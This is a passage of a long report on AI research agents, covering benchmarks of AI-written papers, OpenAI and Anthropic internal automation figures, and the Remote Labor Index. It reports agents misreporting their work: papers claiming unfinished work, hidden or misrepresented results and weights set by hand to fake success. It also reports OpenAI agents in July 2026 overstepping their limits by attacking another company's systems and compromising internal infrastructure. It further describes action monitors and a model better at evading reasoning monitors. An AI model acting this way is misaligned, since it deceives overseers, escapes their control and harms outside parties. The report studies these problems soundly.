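| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 60.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.7% | 51.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 44.3% |

The score of zero partly reflects strict marking, because an agent fails a check if it misses a single condition. Suppose a follow-up has 20 conditions and an agent has an independent 84% chance of meeting each one. It would meet all 20 only about 3% of the time (0.84²⁰). If meeting 90% of the sufficiency conditions were enough, four of Astra's 15 papers would have reached the scientists' standard. The benchmark also compares agents only with one another, so it is hard to say how many good human-written papers would fail it.

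The most common fault found by the integrity check, in 90 papers, was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which could be an innocent error rather than dishonesty. But 68 papers claimed work that the agent had not completed. Opus 4.8 appeared more honest in the shadow evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that it had hidden or misrepresented results in its final papers, and the main agent caught all five cases in which a subagent had done so. However, they had told it to double-check its subagents, and their definition of cheating covered less than Lee and colleagues' check.

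GPT-6 Astra, the highest-scoring agent, also graded the papers, including its own. It graded each paper four times, and a condition counted as met only if it passed at least three times. Lee and colleagues compared Astra's verdicts with the scientists' criticisms of papers by Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The marking schemes covered 97% of the major weaknesses the scientists named, and on those, Astra's verdicts matched theirs about 80% of the time. This suggests that Astra finds most serious faults, but it may still have graded its own papers too generously. The scientists did not review those papers, so Astra's lead is less certain than the weaker agents' failure.

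Lee and colleagues also read the logs of 64 runs. In 58 of them, the agent accepted weak evidence that it had done what the task required. Fable 5, for example, planned to test four kinds of function at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then checked for completeness against the script instead of the original plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though the script had left out four planned runs. In 34 of the 64 runs, agents noticed that they had missed a requirement and wrote up the shortfall instead of trying to fix it, much as the agents in the shadow evaluations did.

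### AI-written papers under peer review

Reviewers have nevertheless accepted some AI-written papers. The Tokyo company Sakana AI submitted three manuscripts by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The company Intology got a paper by its Zochi system into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a major conference on language technology, though people helped with the manuscript and the replies to reviewers.

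Kirgis and colleagues regard peer review as a weak test. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers separately, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. AI systems also write papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many and report only the ones that are accepted. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, submitting 20 would give the developer an 88% chance of having at least one accepted.

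Reviewers who see only the manuscript can also miss serious faults. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 computer science papers for about $9 each. They scored the papers with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the lenient tool that misled the agents in the shadow evaluations. Papers by Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, averaged 5.45 out of 10. They looked competitive because human-written papers averaged 5.34 if ICLR had rejected them and 5.59 if it had accepted them. But the tool scored those two groups only 0.25 points apart, whereas human reviewers scored them 1.52 points apart.

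When AI reviewers could also see the code and logs, Claude Code's average score fell by 0.85 points. Zhang and colleagues then inspected every paper themselves. Results did not match the underlying files in 5% of the papers by Codex, 31% of those by Claude Code and 77% of those by Kimi Code. The researchers judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a top conference. The models are older than those in *Into the Unknown*, but the study explains how a paper can do well in review without supporting research.

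### What a checkable proof changes

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an AI model, many of them with machine-checked proofs. A machine-checked proof is written in a language such as Lean and checked by a program, so it doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention. If the proof skips a step, the program doesn't accept it as complete, however convincing it sounds.

The checker removes several of the problems described above. An agent can't convince itself that it has finished when it hasn't, and a judge from the same company can't be lenient. Selective reporting also matters less, because one accepted conference paper out of 20 may be luck, but a correct proof is correct even if it took a thousand attempts. The checker also gives the agent a reliable signal while it works, which the TabPFN agent lacked.

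A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. For example, if a definition accidentally describes objects that cannot exist, the proof checker will accept a proof of almost any claim about them. An expert has to read every step of manuscripts without a machine-checked proof. The checker doesn't assess whether a theorem is new or interesting, so the number 722 alone is weak evidence of how much the manuscripts contribute to mathematics.

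Most AI research can't use this method, because its claims are about how trained models behave. A proof can't show that an alarm will work on next year's hospital patients. But a program can still check parts of such a paper, such as whether a number in the text matches the log. This check would have caught many of the errors in *Into the Unknown*.

Choosing a worthwhile question is another skill that no proof checker can test. *Into the Unknown* and the shadow evaluations don't test it either, because people supplied the questions. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers. Two AI reviewers rated the papers' correctness at 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5, but their novelty at only 3.0 and 2.2. In 19 of 20 reviews, the reviewers found the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. AI reviews are weak evidence, but a comparison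 in political science had a similar result. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models' study designs were better than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but that the models mostly failed to pick better questions.

### Training research judgment

If an AI judge could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its scores to train better researchers. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility because their AI reviewers rejected both papers. But both were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

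In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) tried training with an AI judge on a more limited problem. They built Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that directs a much larger coding agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex. Faraday decides what to investigate and how to fit it into the time and computing power available, and the coding agent writes most of the code. For each task, Faraday gets a published paper with one results figure removed, and has an hour and a seventh of a GPU to reproduce the experiment behind the figure, usually on a smaller scale. There are 310 tasks from 100 papers, and 242 of the tasks are for training.

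No program can score a scaled-down experiment exactly, so Falck and colleagues had one AI model write a marking scheme for each task and another apply it. The second model compares the new figure with the original, then assesses whether the experiment tests the paper's claim, whether Faraday used its budget well, and whether it acted honestly. They then used these scores to train Faraday by reinforcement learning, with eight attempts at each task.

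The judge also weighted each step by how much it mattered. If an attempt has two steps of equal length and the judge gives them weights of 1.5 and 0.5, training changes Faraday's behaviour three times as strongly for the first step as for the second, while the total change stays the same. This is useful because one bad decision, such as testing on too little data, can ruin an hour of otherwise competent work.

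Faraday scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, which it had trained on, and on 60% of the held-out tasks, which came from papers applying AI to other sciences. The held-out result is better evidence that it learned something general. Falck and colleagues also spent 24 rounds improving GPT-5.5's instructions, but this hardly narrowed the gap, so training taught Faraday something that written advice did not give GPT-5.5.

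One task was to train a small network to produce regular pulses. Training failed at first, and Faraday's coding agent began setting the network's weights by hand to get the right output. Faraday stopped the agent and found a way to train the network properly. In the same situation, GPT-5.5, working alone, steered the network towards the desired behaviour and then chose a saved version that happened to show it.

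How much these results reflect research judgment depends on the AI judge, whose rankings agreed only weakly with those of human experts. The correlation was 0.19, so the judge and a human expert put about 60% of pairs in the same order, compared with about 65% for two human experts. Falck and colleagues had picked tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher. Experts preferred Faraday's attempt to both rivals' in 29 of 41 comparisons, but Falck and colleagues had selected cases in which the judge put Faraday well ahead, and they say the comparison can't show whether people prefer Faraday's work on average.

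Replication also doesn't test much of what went wrong in the shadow evaluations. Faraday gets the question and the expected answer from the paper, so it never has to decide whether to give up on a hypothesis. Falck and colleagues went a little further with 20 tasks that an AI model created by changing a paper's dataset or claim so that no published figure had the answer. Faraday scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 19 of them, but nobody had compared the judge's scores with human opinion on such tasks.

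## Agents at work inside OpenAI and Anthropic

All the tests so far used tasks prepared for the agents. Measuring how much agents speed up the research behind the next models requires evidence from inside the companies, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic began to publish such evidence. Most of it is self-reported by companies that chose what to measure, hold the raw data and sell the agents. METR has since examined Anthropic's internal data, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence before publication.

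### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. People still choose and define the tasks and correct the agent along the way, so the intern falls well short of the automated researcher that OpenAI wants by March 2028.

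In a November update, OpenAI estimated that agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. All of these tasks are much shorter than those in the definition of an intern, which take a few days.

The rates vary widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's own figures with others from two press accounts of the update, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

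| Work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

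The bottom row is a coding task, even though agents do very well on coding benchmarks. A likely reason is that the software that runs OpenAI's models is large, specific to the company and hard to test without real traffic. Lifland and Jurkovic had listed complex codebases and specialised skills among the gaps in their forecast. The 29% for environments matters more directly for self-training, because environments are the tasks and simulated workplaces in which the next model learns.

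### What counts as a success

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify work sessions, and measured difficulty by estimating how long a person would have taken. It counted only tasks whose outcome it could determine, and dropped any point on its charts with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

These rules keep guesses out of the results, but they probably favour the agents. Tasks with clear outcomes are more likely to be ones the agent could check itself, such as getting a crashed job to run again. If a researcher asks why a model has become worse at long documents, the answer may stay uncertain for weeks, and the task would then not be counted.

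OpenAI also warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. This could have a large effect on the overall success rate. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on tasks that involve writing code to run models. If monitoring makes up 30% of the work researchers delegate, the overall success rate is 41%. If it makes up 70%, the overall rate is 63%, although the agents have not improved at either kind of task. Sorting tasks by length, as OpenAI does, only partly prevents this, because a monitoring task and a coding task can both take three hours.

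Some evidence suggests such a shift. Between January and August, OpenAI's researchers used agents more for every kind of work, notably technical help and monitoring, where agents now have their highest success rates. But the researchers also gave agents longer and more complex tasks, which would lower the rates. Without success rates for a fixed set of tasks, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect is larger.

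Agents also often needed human help to succeed. In the six months before the September report, a person corrected or redirected the agent at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An "intern" can therefore succeed at tasks that the agent would fail at alone, so the November figures, which OpenAI describes as showing agents working on their own, are the better guide to automation.

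Someone still has to check which tasks succeeded. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol, may make this checking harder. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, according to their system card, both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks.

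If an agent has a 46% chance of completing a three-hour task, delegating the task saves a researcher time on average only if instructing the agent and checking its work take less than 83 minutes in all. For a six-hour task with a 35% success rate, the limit is 126 minutes. A researcher running one agent can easily stay within these limits. By mid-October, however, over two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16. Spending an hour on each of 16 results would take a person two working days.

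### Where the ideas came from

People supplied most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited people with all of the main ideas, though models helped implement them. Pre-training researchers said they had developed some solutions together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one recalled that Codex had suggested important ideas. These accounts rely on memory, and after a long session with an agent it may be unclear who thought of what.

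The staff also considered themselves better than agents at choosing promising directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pre-training researcher doubted that this advantage would last long. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 already planned experiments more efficiently than human experts, though only on problems that Sherburn had supplied.

The usage data weakly support the same conclusion. OpenAI sorted its agents' text into the phases of Epoch's task list and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. But a decision to abandon a project can fit into one sentence, while the code for its replacement may run to thousands of lines, so counting text would make planning look negligible even if agents did a lot of it.

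Agents have clearly taken over the work of helping researchers whose experiments won't run. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for this, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Traffic also fell in a main internal channel for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel that picked up the questions. This is good evidence because it comes from what people did, not from estimates of how much time they saved. Agents also remove a delay, since a researcher can get an answer at night instead of waiting until morning for a colleague.

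### Anthropic's automation index

OpenAI's figures measure how often agents succeed, while Anthropic has tried to measure how much of the work its model Claude does. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, uses Epoch's scale from 0 to 5 and calls the levels AL0 to AL5. At AL3, the AI "collaborates" with people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the next two levels. At AL4, the AI "leads", doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, solve it and deploy the solution with no person involved.

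By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 kinds of task, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how Anthropic's staff carried out each kind, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

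Claude rated its own contribution, and a second copy of a model may share the first one's mistakes. Written records also have gaps. If a researcher spots a problem in an agent's plan and types "use the other dataset", the correction may leave little trace even though it saved the task. A sample of tasks rated by the people who did them would show how reliable Claude's ratings are.

The jump from 1% to 26% also depends on where the line between the levels falls. If most tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could move a quarter of them into AL4 within months, and the index would rise steeply even though no single task had changed much. Large improvements within AL3 could also leave the index unchanged.

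Most importantly, the index doesn't measure speed, so using it in the bottleneck formula requires some guesses. One possible set of assumptions is that the percentages are shares of working time, the 26% Claude leads takes people no time, another 64% goes 1.5 times as fast, and the remaining 10% is unchanged. The work would then take 0 + 0.64/1.5 + 0.10 = 0.53 of the original time, a speed-up of 1.9. If the 64% didn't get any faster, the speed-up would be only 1.35. The large middle category therefore matters more than the headline figure, but the index doesn't measure how much time is saved there.

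### Why more code need not mean more progress

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's contributors also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. These figures imply that people may still write up to 1.6 times as much code as they used to (20% of eight). Most of Claude's code is therefore an addition to what people wrote before, and its value depends on whether anyone needed it.

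METR (2026) asked in July what eight times as much code would imply about a researcher's total output. One standard economic model, called Cobb-Douglas, treats research as a product of code and everything else:

research output = code^b × other work^(1 − b)

Here b is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If only the amount of code changes, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, when b is a half, and by a factor of about 1.7 when b is a quarter. In this model, researchers can partly replace other work with code, for example by trying out an idea instead of thinking about it for a day.

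The opposite assumption is that each piece of research needs code and other work in a fixed ratio. If coding took half the time, making it instant could at most double the amount of research and useful code. An eightfold rise in code would require much of the new code to be unnecessary or less concise. METR concluded that coding agents produced a more than twofold gain in every model it tried, provided a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025.

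That condition is the weak point in the argument. Thomas Kwa of METR made the same argument in his own post, but says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. A reader of the post objected that a company may now test more product ideas in code while finding good ones about as often as before. The extra code would then make it easier to reject ideas, which is useful but far less valuable than eight times as much research.

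Agents can also speed up work that has little value. In a survey of AI users published in May, METR (2026) separated speed (how much less time tasks take) from value (how much more useful the results are to the team). For example, a researcher might use an agent to build a dashboard in an hour that would have taken two days by hand. The speed-up is sixteenfold, but without the agent the researcher would never have built the dashboard, because it wasn't worth two days. Including such tasks in the average makes the measured speed-up far larger than the gain to the team. METR notes that speed can also understate the benefit, when AI lets people do more valuable work.

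Checking and computing power are also limits. Human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's supply of chips had also grown. A researcher who can run fifty experiments instead of ten will presumably still put the ten best ideas first, and so will likely learn less from each of the other forty.

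The hours OpenAI's agents work have also grown quickly. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. By October the figure was 5.7 per researcher, about eleven times the level at the start of the comparison. The median researcher's daily use rose from around $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. The top tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 a day.

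OpenAI's staff value coding agents less than the hours might suggest. The company asked 101 of them what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, this implies that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The implied gain is smaller if the need to coordinate makes ten people less than ten times as productive as one. The choice was hypothetical and the respondents build the product, but people probably think more carefully about trading away colleagues than about how many times faster they work.

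### Whether progress has sped up

How fast the models improve is a more direct test. For most of 2026 Anthropic did not claim that progress had doubled. The system card for its Mythos model put the acceleration well short of a doubling. Kwa's estimate for individual researchers is higher, and he explains the difference by pointing out that research also needs computing power. Later system cards gave higher estimates than the Mythos card, with a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the one for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5.

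In May, METR (2026), an outside reviewer, assessed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered Anthropic's staff survey especially weak because of its small sample and the way the questions were worded. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

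METR then spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic's training data, computing use, unreleased models' results and interviews with staff. On 5 November, it reported that progress, measured by Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 after allowing for other sources of error. The 1.9 estimate is higher than the one in the Haiku card because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

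METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, progress without AI would run at about 1.2 times the old pace instead of 1.9 times. Anthropic's staff told METR that research advances mainly through people using AI as an assistant, but METR saw signs that contributions by AI alone would soon matter more.

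In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that AI sped up their own work by far more. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports an average of about twelve times with the best internal model, double the figure from a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. If the twelvefold figure were right and research depended only on staff, the index should have risen much faster than it did.

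The 1.9 figure has weaknesses too. METR says it may hold only for "well specified tasks" that a program or a language model can grade, and not for messy ones, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. Progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, and METR's own staff disagreed about how to interpret the data. However, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

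Readers can't settle these doubts themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

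OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. Its frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the Epoch index since August 2025, while its use of agents grew many times over. That is 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for the field since late 2024. However, METR's comparison for Anthropic starts earlier, in March 2024, before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration it found in April to these models. Some of Anthropic's 1.9 could therefore reflect their arrival, whereas the 14-point trend begins after the first of them appeared and already includes much of their effect. OpenAI's scores may also not yet show all the gains from agents, because faster research can't improve a model that has already finished training.

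Ramez Naam sees no sign of an intelligence explosion in OpenAI's data. In September he read the company's success rates on real research tasks as roughly flat. In a later comparison with METR's chart, he also found that the length of tasks agents could do with 80% success grew slowly between June and October. If he is right, agents have improved quickly on benchmarks but barely at all on the work that matters for self-training.

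One reply is that outsiders see the speed-up too late. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see an unchanged trend apart from one jump, at Mythos. That reading no longer fits once you add Anthropic's unreleased models. This is a good answer to the claim that model progress is steady, but it doesn't answer Naam's main point, because the unreleased models' scores also come from benchmarks.

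OpenAI's figures for March and October are better evidence, because they describe real work. On METR's tasks, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. At OpenAI, the failure rate on two-to-four-hour tasks fell from 77% to 54% in seven months, which cut the odds of failure by a factor of 2.9. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the odds fell by a factor of 3.6. If METR's relationship between task length and failure held for OpenAI's tasks, these gains would amount to 1.8 and 2.1 doublings of the time horizon, or one doubling every three to four months. That would be at least as fast as the 131-day doubling time METR measured.

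The same calculation puts the 50% horizon at two to three hours in October, whereas METR measured at least 16 hours for an early Mythos model in the spring. So Naam seems to be right that agents are much worse at real research tasks than METR's chart suggests, but the March and October figures do not show that agents are improving more slowly. His 80% figures could still be correct if agents improved most before June, or improved more on hard tasks than on those they nearly always complete. A change in the tasks researchers delegate could also distort either result.

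### Staying within authorised limits

An agent that finishes its tasks is of little use to a laboratory if it also does things it has no permission to do. In July 2026 some of OpenAI's research agents acted outside their limits and attacked another company's systems. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service in which its models train, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure. It then restored the service with much tighter restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

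OpenAI says computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their work to fit the new restrictions. Some runs with Astra-class models continued, but between 20 July and 6 August most of that computing went to testing the safety and security improvements.

From 7 August, researchers also had to run Astra in more secure environments, because early evidence suggested that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that the other models started with about three times as many GPUs as the Astra-class models, and that the total fell by about 2%.

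Restricting one model therefore moved the computing elsewhere and hardly reduced the amount in use. An experiment on an older model may be a poor substitute for one on the model a laboratory wants to improve, and GPU counts can't measure that loss. But the counts do suggest that limits on a single model may slow a company's research as a whole less than they slow work on that model.

The incidents also changed what people worked on. Documented working time on safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77% between January and September, with faster growth after July. This was the largest absolute increase of any research area. OpenAI attributes the rise to new hires and to researchers who moved from other work.

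Supervision at this scale has to be largely automatic. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, Mint reports. A monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. That month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which reach a person.

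Some of the blocked actions were probably harmless, and the monitors may have missed others that were not. Still, the volume makes this requirement demanding. An agent that stayed within its limits in 99.99% of decisions would overstep them 100,000 times in a billion decisions. Success rates of 46% or even 80% can be useful when a person discards the failures, but discarding an agent's work doesn't undo an attack on another company's computers.

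Monitoring may also become less dependable as models improve. In some but not all of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning, according to thezvi's account of the system card. The card also lists GPT-6.2 Astra as OpenAI's first released model to meet the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

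## Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

Most of the economy has little to do with AI research, so agents would also have to do paid work such as architecture, video editing and music to change it. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) to test whether they can. It has 240 projects that human professionals had completed, mostly for paying clients, and it measures how often an agent's result is at least as good as the professional's.

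### Where the projects came from

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work. The freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours through the site. The researchers paid them about $41 per project for samples of past work and received 550 projects. After removing unsuitable projects and adding some from other sources, they had 240.

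Each project consists of a brief describing the work, the input files, and the professional's finished result. The professionals also reported their hours and fees. The projects took a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. In total, the projects took over 6,000 hours of work worth about $144,000.

The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including animation, 3D modelling, architecture, audio and data analysis. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires a team, physical labour or conversation with the client. They also left out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and content writing, because AI could already do many of those writing projects.

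The RLI excludes writing, which makes it harder than the real market, and work with clients and teams, which probably makes it easier. Its score therefore doesn't estimate how much freelance work AI can do.

### From the brief to the verdict

One client wanted new designs for an apartment. The brief asked for six furniture layouts and three versions of the bathroom, each version with at least three realistic pictures and the 3D model used to make them. For the best layout, the designer also had to draw plans for the lighting, electrical outlets, floors and toilet installation. The input files included photos, measurements and a scan of the official floor plan. The plan was in metric units, but the furniture layouts had to be in feet and inches. According to Brand and Burnham, the designer reported spending 22 hours on the project.

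An agent gets the same brief and files, with the instruction "Do not ask any questions". Three human judges then compare its result with the professional's and rate it as a reasonable client would:

1. The client would reject it.
2. It meets the brief as well as the professional's result, and the client would accept it.
3. The client would accept it, and it is better than the professional's result.

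The judges decide each score by majority, and the automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the agent gets a 2 or a 3. Judges can't penalize an agent for a small flaw that the professional's work also has, but they can stop reviewing as soon as they find a fault that makes the result unusable.

On the apartment project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model had malformed shapes and no surface textures. A client who wanted to move the basin would have had no proper model to edit. The Center for AI Safety found that newer AI models drew more accurate floor plans and more detailed 3D models, and that Fable 5's were the best. Still, a client would not have accepted Fable 5's work as finished.

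Mazeika and colleagues report that their judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. Because nearly every result failed, agreement would be high even by chance. Two judges who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' other checks are better evidence. They re-examined every result the judges had passed and a random sample of 50 projects, and found no wrongly failed results in that sample.

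The index doesn't measure how often a second professional would match the first one's work. Some competent freelancers would presumably fall short too, so 100% may be an unrealistic standard even for people.

### Why the first agents failed

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults that judges found in about 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents. One result could have several faults, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

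| Fault | Share of results | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | An 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one |
| Unusable files | 17.6% | Empty or corrupt files, or the wrong format |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different from one view to the next |

Between 36% and 53% of the results were incomplete or had unusable files, depending on how much those categories overlap. People without design training could notice some of these problems, such as a video that is far too short. The agents often failed to check their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a building from several sides or playing a game.

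The few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and data. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, designed logos and built interactive charts. The successful projects were also relatively cheap. The best agent when the index launched, a commercial product called Manus, completed projects worth $1,720 in total, or about $290 each, less than half the average fee.

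### From 2.5% to 15.8%

Scores rose slowly at first and then much faster. The table uses figures from the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The project counts are calculated from the percentages.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | Manus's own product |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 | Improved version of the original scaffold |
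| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | Claude Cowork |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 | Codex CLI with a critic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 | Claude Code with a critic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Claude Code with a critic |

Fable 5 originally scored 16.1%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that judges had evaluated only 218 of its projects before the US government restricted access to the model. The later score of 15.8% matches 38 successes out of all 240 projects, so the missing results probably came in afterwards. These July scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, so current agents may do better.

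Scale Labs gives no confidence intervals. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, Fable 5's interval would run from about 12% to 21%. Chance could easily explain the five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but it probably doesn't explain Fable 5's lead over both.

Part of the rise comes from better scaffolds. For the three newest models, the Center for AI Safety raised the time limit from one hour to 24 and provided a virtual computer with over 30 professional applications, and a GPU for projects that needed one. It also added a critic, a second agent that inspects each result as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises its work until the critic accepts it or the budget runs out. The critic addresses the 2025 agents' failure to check their work. The Center for AI Safety says this improves results but doesn't say by how much.

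The best way to separate the effects of the model and the scaffold would be to run an old model in the new scaffold, but the leaderboard has no such result. Opus 4.5 had more time and software than the first agents but completed only nine projects, which suggests that those two changes alone did not help much. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are easier to compare because both used Claude Code with the same tools, time limit and critic. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50, but mainly because it costs more per token, so most of the increase from 8.3% to 15.8% probably comes from the model. The doubling from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 could come from the model or the scaffold.

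It is harder to say which kinds of project improved, because the Center for AI Safety doesn't break the scores down by category. It does show three examples of Fable 5's work: the apartment, a 3D model of an engagement ring, and an animated advertisement for a tree-care company. All three are visibly better than older models' attempts, but the ring still has crude prongs and none would satisfy a client. The examples show agents getting closer on visual work, but they don't show which 38 projects Fable 5 completed.

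The center also tried to replace its human judges with an AI judge that opened the files in real applications. It adjusted the judge until its average pass rate for four older agents matched the human rate of 3.3%. But the judge was far too lenient on newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's results and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, each more than twice the human figure. To spot GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture, for example, a judge has to open the 3D model and inspect it, and agents are still poor at using such software. The newer models seem to have improved faster at making work look finished than at finishing it, and a developer who used this judge to train the next model would risk widening that gap.

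Another surprise was that agents succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken a professional longer, so METR's method of calculating time horizons doesn't work here. Some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, is still too hard for agents, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. With so few successes, a moderate decline in success on longer projects would be hard to detect, but one as steep as METR found on software tasks should be visible.

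### Why GDPval and APEX-Agents scores are higher

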